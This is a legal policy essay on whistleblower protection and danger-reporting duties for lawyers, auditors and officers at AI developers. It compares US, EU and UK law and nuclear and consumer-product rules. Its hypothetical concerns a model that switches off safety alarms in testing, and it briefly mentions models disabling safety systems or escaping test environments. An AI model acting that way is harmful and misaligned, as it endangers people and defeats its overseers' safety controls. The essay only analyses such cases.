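The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a second federal claim, with double back pay and a filing deadline of at least six years instead of 180 days. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously limited this claim to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, an executive at a property company, had reported suspected violations only to senior management before the company dismissed him, so he had no claim under Dodd-Frank.

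The government warned the Court that this reading would hurt lawyers and auditors, who often have to report inside the company first. The Court answered that they gain protection as soon as they also tell the SEC. That is a fair reading of the statute, which defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. But a company's lawyer may tell the SEC only in the few situations Part 205 or a state rule allows, and an auditor who reports to the SEC before completing the steps in Section 10A may breach confidentiality. Following their professional rules carefully can therefore delay the stronger protection for lawyers and auditors.

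Another weakness of the claim is that a company can force an SEC whistleblower who signed an arbitration agreement into private arbitration, as Outten & Golden's *New GAO Report Addresses Whistleblower Protections & Incentives* (2026) points out. Section 806 bars forced arbitration of claims brought under it.

### Awards from the SEC

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. It has paid more than $2.2 billion in total, according to Outten & Golden, including $279 million to one person. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that awards fell to $60 million in fiscal year 2025.

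If the SEC collected $50 million from the developer in version A for lying to investors, the person who reported the lie could receive between $5 million and $15 million. Someone who reported a breach of SB 53 that misled no investor would receive nothing, and neither would someone who reported in version C.

Lawyers usually cannot collect SEC whistleblower awards. The SEC does not give awards for information that a lawyer learned from privileged communications or from representing a client, unless Part 205, a state conduct rule or some other law permits the lawyer to disclose it. Even when the SEC would allow an award, state ethics rules may forbid the lawyer from taking it. In 2013 the New York County Lawyers' Association advised that seeking an award would generally give a lawyer a conflict of interest with the client.

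The SEC also excludes most information that an outside accountant learns about a client during an audit that securities law requires. The same goes for internal auditors, compliance staff, and directors and officers who hear of a problem from someone else or through the company's compliance system. But anyone in these groups can qualify in any of the following cases:

- They reasonably believe that reporting is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or investors.
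- They reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since they told the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or their supervisor.

Congress also barred awards to outside auditors for information from an audit if submitting it would be contrary to Section 10A. An auditor can still earn an award by reporting that the audit firm itself broke the law, for example by ignoring a client's illegal act.

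The SEC has made at least one award under the 120-day exception, paying over $300,000 in 2014 to an employee with audit and compliance duties who had waited 120 days while the company did nothing. That wait is too long when a model is due for release next week. The exception for financial injury has no waiting period, but it would not help an employee whose only concern was a risk to human life.

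The awards rule probably does some good by making insiders report problems to the company first. An auditor who could earn millions by going straight to the SEC would have a reason to let a problem grow. Excluding lawyers from awards is also defensible, since clients would be foolish to confide in someone who could earn money by reporting what they said. But it seems wrong to leave lawyers without reliable job protection as well, because that protection would let them keep their jobs without paying them to report.

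### Whom SB 53 protects

Unlike the federal laws, SB 53 can protect an employee who reports a danger even if the developer has broken no law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger" (text on FindLaw). The law also protects reports that the developer has violated SB 53's own rules on frontier models.

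The employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another safety employee with power to investigate or fix the problem. The list leaves out journalists, customers and outside evaluators. It also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though developers send their incident reports there. Even if the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been warning METR, an outside evaluator, of a catastrophic risk, this section would not obviously have protected them.

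If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. They must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that a director named in a report doesn't receive that report.

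Protection depends largely on who counts as a "covered employee", which, according to FindLaw, means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

An in-house lawyer who decides which incidents the company must report to the state has a good argument for qualifying, because that work addresses the risk of such incidents. A lawyer who reviews release statements has a weaker argument, and one who negotiates office leases has none. The lawyer in the invented case could strengthen their argument by getting safety review written into their job description before any dispute.

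Outside lawyers, auditors and contractors do not qualify, because they are not the developer's employees. The staff of an outside evaluator do not qualify either, even though their whole job is to assess these risks. This exclusion is hard to justify, because a developer can retaliate against a contractor more easily than against an employee, by declining to renew the contract.

Even an in-house lawyer who qualifies for protection under SB 53 should hesitate to report to the Attorney General. SB 53 forbids the developer to retaliate, but it doesn't release the lawyer from the duty of confidentiality under a separate California statute. In version C, where no crime is involved, the lawyer could win the employment case and still lose their licence, a risk they would not face by reporting to a superior.

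Employees not covered by SB 53 can still use Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law* describes as the state's principal whistleblower protection. Section 1102.5 covers reports of conduct that an employee reasonably believes is illegal, so a lease lawyer who reported a breach of SB 53 to the general counsel would be protected. But it does not stop an employer from acting against someone who violates attorney-client privilege, and it does not cover version C. New York's equivalent, Section 740, is broader because it also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

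### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress on May 15, 2025. The bill would protect people who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover reports made to federal authorities, to Congress or inside the company.

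The bill had not passed by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the yearly defense bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That gave it a better chance, since Congress passes a defense bill every year, usually in December. A discussion draft from the U.S. House, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has its own section on AI whistleblowers.

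The wording about danger comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues prefer it to SB 53's standard because it does not require the danger to be catastrophic, so the danger from a model that might kill ten people could qualify.

Gitau and colleagues argue that no other federal whistleblower law contains the words "appropriately respond", and that an employer could call almost any response appropriate. In version C, the developer would argue that its directors had read the report, weighed the risk and made a decision. A court might accept this argument, which would defeat the bill's purpose in the case that existing law covers worst.

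The bill covers contractors as well as current and former employees. It defines an employer broadly, as anyone in commerce who pays a person for work, and the U.S. Senate's text does not limit the definition to AI companies. So an audit firm or law firm could not dismiss its own employee for a protected report about a client. But Gitau and colleagues point out that an evaluator's staff would have no claim against the developer, which does not employ them. They propose covering anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

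For lawyers, the most important word in the bill may be "lawful", because the bill forbids retaliation only for a "lawful act" of providing information. Section 806 has the same limit. If state rules forbid a lawyer to disclose something, the developer will argue that disclosing it was not lawful. Congress could settle this by stating in the Act whether it overrides state confidentiality rules.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

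The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The European Commission opened a channel for reporting such breaches in November 2025, so for more than eight months people could report a breach without being sure the directive would protect them.

The Directive protects more kinds of people than SB 53, including the self-employed and anyone who works for a contractor or supplier. They can report to their organization or directly to the authorities. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The Directive also treats conduct that defeats a rule's purpose as a breach, even if it doesn't violate the rule's wording, which might help someone who reported version C as contrary to the aims of the AI Act.

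Lawyers gain much less, because the Directive leaves national and EU rules on legal privilege intact. Under its preamble, members of other professions, such as accountants, can be protected for revealing information that their professional rules would otherwise keep secret, if this is necessary to reveal a breach. An auditor may therefore be able to report a client's violation of the AI Act when the client's lawyer cannot.

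Britain left the EU before the Directive took effect, but its own 1998 law protects workers who disclose a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. A 2 percent chance of an accident may not count as "likely". The law also denies protection to lawyers who disclose privileged information, so it would help an engineer at Google DeepMind more than one of the company's solicitors.

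### Who has protection in versions A, B and C

The table applies if the developer is a large listed company in California, the false statement in version A reached investors, and the danger counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The last row covers people who work in the EU.

| Who reports | Version A: false safety statement | Version B: results kept from the board | Version C: known danger, no law broken |
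|---|---|---|---|
| In-house lawyer | Protection for telling superiors or the board, and the SEC where Part 205 permits it | Protection for telling superiors if the silence broke SB 53 or an SEC rule, or if an ethics rule required the report | Protection for telling superiors, if the lawyer's job includes safety risk; none that is reliable for telling outsiders |
| Outside lawyer | Protection against the law firm, but not against losing the client, for telling superiors at the firm, or the SEC where Part 205 permits it | Little, unless the silence looks like fraud | None |
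| Auditor | Protection against the audit firm, but not against losing the client, for telling superiors at the firm, or the SEC as Section 10A provides | Little, unless the silence looks like fraud | None |
| Contractor who tests models | Probably, for telling superiors or a federal agency | Little, unless the silence looks like fraud | None, unless Congress passes the federal bill |
| Safety engineer employed by the developer | Protection for telling superiors, a federal authority or the Attorney General | The same | The same |
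| Worker or auditor in the EU | Protection for telling the company or the authorities, if the lie breaches the AI Act or another law the Directive covers | The same, if the silence breaches such a law | Only if the release defeats the purpose of such a law |

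## Extending the duties to dangers that are not illegal

The reporting duties of lawyers and auditors rarely help in version C, where the directors have lawfully approved a release that might kill 500 people, because nearly all of those duties begin with a violation. Legislators and professional bodies could change this in four ways:

1. Turn developers' safety commitments into law, so that breaking one triggers the existing duties.
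2. Require lawyers and auditors to report serious dangers to the board, legal or not.
3. Permit or require them to report such dangers outside the company.
4. Leave the professions alone and make named officers of the developer report dangers to a regulator.

### Turning safety commitments into law

California's SB 53 already requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, but lets the developer decide what to promise. A stricter law could require each developer to state the largest risk to life it will accept, and could forbid releases that exceed that limit. Suppose the developer in version C had set its limit at a 0.1 percent chance of an accident that kills more than 50 people. Its own staff estimate the chance at 2 percent, 20 times the limit, so the release would be illegal.

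The lawyer and the auditor would then have a violation to report. Section 10A covers violations of any law, so a listed developer's auditor would have to make sure the audit committee knew. A California lawyer would have to refer the matter to a higher authority in the company if the violation was likely to injure the company substantially. The directors already know about the danger, but they would now hear that approving the release is illegal. Delaware treats directors who knowingly break the law as disloyal, which gives them a stronger reason to stop than a lawyer's opinion that the release is unwise.

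People near the plant would gain less. A California lawyer still could not warn them, because a 2 percent chance of an accident is not "likely" enough for the state's exception. An auditor would still have to find a material effect on the accounts before writing to the SEC.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force in the United States. In negligence cases, courts can fault a company for omitting a reasonable precaution even if its whole industry omits it. In 1932, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not equipping it with a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A court might similarly hold an AI developer to the risk management framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology,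 a federal agency. But negligence requires an injury, so under this argument the lawyer in version C would have nothing to report on the day of the release.

The hard part of this design is deciding who sets the limit. A developer that must obey its own limit has a reason to choose a lenient one, or to pressure the engineers who make the estimates. A regulator could set the limit instead, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate such small probabilities. A promise to do something specific, such as fixing any model that disables a safety system in testing, is easier to enforce, but it covers only the dangers that somebody anticipated.

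### Reporting danger to the board

Lawyers may already raise a danger that breaks no law with the board if they think doing so serves the company's interest. The second design would require them to do so when the danger is a serious risk to life, and would give auditors a matching duty. This would not breach confidentiality, because the report stays inside the company. No one appears to have proposed it for AI developers. The PCAOB's stalled 2023 proposal would have required auditors to tell audit committees more, but only about illegal acts.

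In version C, the duty would achieve little because the directors have already read the test report. Moser and Keller recount that the law professors Jill Fisch and Kenneth Rosen made the same point about Section 307, arguing that it would have changed little at Enron. Enron's directors knew about many of the suspect transactions and approved them. They even waived the company's ethics code so that the finance chief could take part.

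The duty would be more useful in a lawful variant of version B, where managers honestly think the results are too preliminary to pass on. The board would then hear about the alarms from the lawyer.

Requiring the directors to record their reasons for going ahead might even help a little in version C. People who must sign a decision that carries a 2 percent chance of killing 500 others may look harder for a fix. The directors should record their reasons in the board's minutes, since a letter to the lawyer would probably be privileged and a jury might never see it.

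### Reporting danger outside the company

The milder form of the third design would permit disclosure but not require it. The ABA could replace "reasonably certain death" with "a substantial risk of death", and California could drop its requirement of a crime. The lawyer in version C could then tell the plant's owner that the model switches off alarms, and the owner could refuse the model or install alarms that the model cannot control. Auditors would need a similar exception, and both professions would need protection from retaliation.

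The stricter form would require disclosure. No one seems to have proposed this for the lawyers or financial auditors of AI developers, though Illinois and a few other states may already require it of lawyers if their rules are read broadly.

In Britain, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires banks, accountants and lawyers who handle certain kinds of transaction to tell the National Crime Agency if they know or suspect that someone is laundering money, or have reasonable grounds to. Failing to report can bring up to five years in prison, and warning the client about a report can also be a crime. The agency has recently received more than 850,000 reports a year, most of them from banks and well under 1 percent from lawyers.

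The lawyers' small share could mean that they see little laundering or that they dislike reporting clients. The exceptions are also wide. Lawyers need not report what they learn in privileged circumstances, and in *Bowman v Fels* (2005) the Court of Appeal decided that the main money-laundering offences do not cover the ordinary conduct of litigation. An AI rule with the same exception for privilege would often not apply in version C, because the developer gave its lawyer the test report to get legal advice.

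The Law Commission, which reviews English law for the government, criticized the system in 2019 for producing too many poor reports. About 15 percent of the reports it sampled did not meet the threshold of suspicion. People will report too much when they face prison for staying silent but no penalty for a needless report.

European law also limits what a government can demand of lawyers. In Case C-694/20, decided in December 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a duty on advisers to report certain cross-border tax arrangements. Countries could exempt lawyers bound by privilege, but an exempt lawyer had to notify the other advisers involved that they must make the report. A Flemish bar association challenged this requirement, and the court struck it down. It reasoned that even the fact of consulting a lawyer is confidential, and that the notice would reveal it to the other advisers and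 eventually to the tax authorities. The court also considered the notice unnecessary, because the other advisers and the taxpayer had their own reporting duties.

The judgment doesn't rule out every reporting duty for lawyers. In *Michaud v. France* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, accepted a French duty to report suspected money laundering. It noted that the duty didn't cover lawyers' work defending clients, and that the head of the local bar screened each report before the authorities saw it. Preventing deaths is also a stronger reason for disclosure than collecting tax. But a European legislature that already required developers to report the dangers they create would struggle to show why the developers' lawyers must report them too. Accountants would have a weaker objection, because in 2024 the Court of Justice declined to extend lawyers' protection to tax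 advisers who are not lawyers.

### Putting the duty on named officers

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose something close to the fourth design. They want developers to give governments the results of safety tests, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and accounts of near misses as well as actual harm. Independent experts would also receive much of this information, as would other developers that contribute reports of their own. The duty would fall on the company, whereas an American nuclear rule also binds individuals.

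*Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (10 CFR Part 21, 1977) requires directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, operate or supply nuclear facilities to report certain defects to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies that make or sell consumer goods to make similar reports to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

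| | Part 21 | Section 15(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Firms, and their directors and responsible officers | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers |
| Trigger | A defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or a violation related to such a hazard | A defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or a breach of a safety rule |
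| Time to investigate | 60 days, after which the firm must send an interim report | Normally up to 10 working days |
| Deadline for reporting | 2 days after the officer receives the finding, with a written report within 30 days | 24 hours |
| Must someone have been hurt? | No | No |

Neither rule covers version C, since the plant is not nuclear and the model is not a consumer product. Section 15(b) has the more useful trigger, because a 2 percent chance of killing 500 people, which the developer could remove by fixing the model, looks like an unreasonable risk of death. Under Part 21, a defect usually has to involve a departure from the technical requirements in a purchase contract or an approved design, so the model might have no defect if the plant's owner never specified that it must leave the alarms on.

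An AI rule could combine Section 15(b)'s trigger with Part 21's personal duty. The developer's head of safety would have to notify a regulator within two days of learning that a model posed an unreasonable risk to life. In version C, the test report would trigger the duty, and the board's approval would not remove it. If the regulator had no power to stop the release, notifying it would not protect anyone at the plant, so the head of safety should also have to tell customers.

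This design would also let lawyers use the existing rules, because the officer's failure to notify the regulator would be a violation of law that a lawyer could take to the board.

Part 21 could also be a model for rules covering outside evaluators. It treats safety-related testing and consulting as part of the component to which they relate, so officers of an outside testing firm can have a duty to report.

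### How well companies obey danger-based rules

Compliance with Part 21 has been poor. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011), the operators of at least 28 percent of American reactors did not routinely report defects unless a separate rule on events also required it. That rule generally applies only if a plant loses a safety function, which a defective pump seldom causes because plants have backup equipment. In ten months, NRC staff found 24 event reports that described probable defects nobody had reported under Part 21.

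The confusion came from a 1991 amendment meant to prevent duplicate reports. Many plant operators concluded that checking a defect against the event rule was enough, even when that rule did not require a report. The NRC had imposed no civil penalties on operators for these lapses in at least eight years.

The NRC started work on a clearer rule but abandoned it in 2016 to save money. By the time of the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into Counterfeit, Fraudulent, and Suspect Items* (2022), Part 21 reports from operating plants had fallen by at least half since 2011. Better components might explain some of the fall, but probably not all. At one plant, the shaft of an emergency water pump snapped soon after installation and turned out to be counterfeit. The operator did not report it, because its compliance manager thought Part 21 stopped applying once a part was in use.

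The same thing could easily happen with AI. Most of the incidents that SB 53 makes reportable require actual harm. If California added a rule about dangers, it should specify that complying with the incident rule does not satisfy the new one. The reporting period should also begin when someone first sees the dangerous behaviour. Under Part 21, the 60 days begin only when someone has finished the document that first identifies the problem, so engineers can delay the deadline by taking longer to write it.

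Companies report much more often under Section 15(b). In *Joint Statement*, Kaye, then chairman of the CPSC, put the number at 500 to 600 reports a year around 2016. Companies had filed roughly 5,300 reports in ten years, and the agency had settled 120 cases for civil penalties. Almost 40 percent of those settlements concerned clothes with drawstrings.

Nobody knows how many reports companies should have made. *Hazardous Waits* (Lincoln 2008), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, examined 46 cases in which the agency had fined companies for reporting late. The companies had waited an average of 993 days to report, and the agency took at least another 209 days to tell the public. The sample contains only companies that the agency fined, so the typical delay must be shorter. By November 1999, Hoover had redesigned a vacuum cleaner switch that could overheat, but it did not tell the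 agency about the older machines until July 2004, after customers had reported dozens of fires. An AI developer could likewise fix a fault in its next model without reporting it, while customers keep using the old one.

In 2008 Congress raised the maximum penalty for a related series of violations from $1.825 million to $15 million. Kaye still complained in 2015 that some companies preferred to "get through the season", then report and pay the penalty. Under SB 53, where the maximum is $1 million, a developer with a valuable release would be similarly tempted to delay reporting and pay the penalty.

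Prison is harder to treat as a business cost. In June 2025 a federal judge sentenced two businessmen, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, to 38 and 40 months in prison for conspiracy and for failing to report dehumidifiers linked to house fires, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution*. They were the first executives convicted of failing to report under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972. Both appealed, according to Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

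Companies face prosecution too. Royal Sovereign, an importer of air conditioners, told the agency that it knew of two fires when it knew of at least 16. In April 2026 it received an $8 million criminal fine in addition to a $16 million civil penalty, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026).

### Would companies stop confiding in their lawyers?

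Some critics argued that even a duty to report up would make clients confide less. Moser and Keller describe a worry that employees would hold back information because Part 205 might require a lawyer to report a violation unrelated to the work at hand. But they also observed, within about a year of the reporting-up rules taking effect, that lawyers and companies had generally accepted them. This evidence is early, but it suggests that a duty to tell the board about dangers would do little harm.

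The objection is much stronger against reporting out. A developer that fears its lawyer will warn customers can withhold the test results from the lawyer. Koniak and colleagues reply that companies cannot do business without lawyers. That is true of a share offering, but a company can release a model without a lawyer reading the tests. The allegations about Meta's research on young users suggest that a company worried about liability may go further and discourage its staff from recording a danger at all.

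A legislature could make it harder for companies to keep safety test results from their lawyers by requiring the general counsel to certify, before each release, that they have received every result. Hiding a result would then be illegal. But the general counsel can't know what they haven't seen, so the requirement works only if engineers also have a safe way to report that a certificate is wrong.

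Lawmakers should also be a little sceptical when companies predict how secrecy will affect reporting. In 1981 Congress barred the CPSC from publishing most of what companies report under Section 15(b). Industry lobbyists had argued that confidentiality would encourage companies to report more. According to Kaye, the opposite happened. This casts doubt on the lobbyists' prediction, but it does not show that confidentiality reduces reporting, because other things may have changed at the same time.

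The fourth design avoids most of the problem, because lawyers keep their clients' secrets and somebody else makes the report. But engineers may avoid telling the responsible officer. To address this, Part 21 requires firms to adopt procedures for evaluating defects and passing the findings to an officer. Firms must also display the rule at their premises, and keep their evaluations for at least five years so that an inspector can find out what the engineers knew.

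### Can lawyers and accountants judge the danger?

Few lawyers could say whether a model that switches off alarms in a simulation would do so in a real plant. Under Part 21, a supplier that finds a deviation but cannot evaluate it must inform its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it. A lawyer could similarly pass on the test report unedited, with a note that they cannot judge it.

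In version C the lawyer would not need to judge much, because the developer's own staff have estimated the risk. But the developer could respond by telling its staff to stop estimating risk. A reporting rule should therefore also list specific events that trigger a report, such as a model disabling a safety system or escaping its test environment. A lawyer can recognize these events without knowing how likely they are to cause an accident.

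The objection is more serious for financial auditors, who rarely see test results. A duty to report dangers would achieve little unless auditors also had to look for them, which would be expensive.

### Would regulators receive too many reports?

Suppose lawyers at AI developers come across 1,000 safety concerns a year, 10 of them serious, and report 80 percent of the serious concerns and 10 percent of the others. The regulator then receives 8 real warnings and 99 false alarms, so only about 7 percent of its 107 reports are real. The lawyers have judged about nine in ten concerns correctly, but most of their reports are still false alarms because so few of the concerns are serious.

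Suppose engineers review the 107 reports before the regulator sees them, and confirm 90 percent of the serious ones and 5 percent of the rest.

| | All concerns | Flagged by lawyers | Confirmed by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 10 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Not serious | 990 | 99 | 5.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 107 | 12.2 |
| Share that is serious | 1% | 7% | 59% |

The second review cuts the regulator's work by almost nine-tenths and misses about one additional serious danger. But this estimate depends on the engineers' mistakes being unrelated to the lawyers'. If both groups rely on the same misleading summary of the tests, the engineers will confirm many false alarms and miss what the summary left out. Engineers who want the release to proceed may also reject real warnings. An outside evaluator or the regulator's own staff would be safer reviewers. They should keep the rejected reports, since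 several weak reports about the same behaviour may add up to a strong one.

Even without the second review, 107 reports may be worth reading. If each costs $50,000 to check, the total is $5.35 million, or about $670,000 for each real danger. If each real danger carried ten expected deaths, as in version C, and the regulator could prevent them, checking would cost about $67,000 per death prevented. That is far less than the roughly $13 million at which transport regulators value preventing a death.

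The money-laundering figures are a poor guide to how many reports an AI regulator would receive. Britain requires many thousands of firms to report a very common crime on mere suspicion, whereas there are only a few leading AI developers. Consumer products are a closer comparison. Their regulator, the CPSC, advises companies "when in doubt, report", and acknowledges that many of the reports it receives require no corrective action.

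That advice makes sense only if the agency has people to read the reports. The CPSC had about 545 employees in fiscal year 2024, but its 2026 budget request would pay for only 459, and by April 2026 it had only one commissioner left, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2026). For AI, Kolt and colleagues want the government bodies that receive reports to have technical expertise, secure systems, independence, and the authority to respond. An agency without its own engineers might not be able to pick out the 8 real warnings.

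### The designs under Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman's four conditions for using gatekeepers concern misconduct, but they work reasonably well if one substitutes "serious danger".

His first condition is that ordinary penalties cannot deter the harm. Nobody can penalize a lawful release, so the condition holds in version C. Turning safety commitments into law would create a penalty. If the penalty were large and developers expected the state to enforce it, there would be less need for gatekeepers.

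The second condition is that private incentives are inadequate. Developers lose money and customers when their models hurt people, but a company worth $10 billion cannot lose more than $10 billion, even if its model does $100 billion of damage. It may also fear that a rival will release a model first.

The designs differ most on the third condition, that the gatekeepers can and will prevent harm reliably. Companies can keep test results from lawyers, and auditors seldom see them. The officer who approves releases is much harder to bypass, but is the least independent of the three because their pay and career may depend on the release. The law would therefore need personal penalties to make them report. The record of Part 21 shows that a personal duty achieves little when the regulator does not enforce it.

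Reporting to the board best meets the fourth condition, reasonable cost, because it breaches no confidence and needs no new agency. Requiring lawyers to report outside the company meets it least well, since they may lose access to the information they would have to report.

The duty on named officers looks the most promising, and a duty on lawyers to tell the board would add little burden and is worth including. Lawyers should also be allowed to warn people of a substantial risk of death, in case the officers stay silent. Requiring lawyers to warn outsiders seems likely to do more harm than good, and there is little reason to give financial auditors a new duty.

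### The case for leaving the rules as they are

A serious argument against extending the duties this way is that legislatures decide which risks a society will accept. They let companies sell cars and run airlines knowing that some people will die. If releasing a model like the one in version C is unacceptable, a legislature should forbid it. Until then, an unelected lawyer who warns outsiders about a lawful release is overriding a decision that the law leaves to the company's directors.

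A new duty to report dangers could also lead companies to hide false safety statements from lawyers who would have corrected them. Suppose lawyers now correct eight such statements a year before publication, and the duty leads companies to hide a quarter of them. Two more false statements would then reach the public each year. The duty would have to prevent enough harm in cases like version C to outweigh this, and nobody can show that it would.

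Defenders of the current rules can also point out that the SEC has never enforced Part 205 and that the NRC has rarely enforced Part 21 against plant operators. Another duty might produce little except paperwork. Engineers know more about the danger than lawyers do, and SB 53 already protects those responsible for safety if they report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General.

These are good reasons not to make lawyers report lawful dangers to outsiders. They are weaker against requiring the developer's officers to report, since lawyers could still keep their clients' confidences. The argument that legislatures should decide which risks to accept even supports this requirement, because legislatures need to know what the risks are. A state should not have to rely on a brave employee to learn that a company has knowingly accepted a 2 percent chance of killing 500 people.
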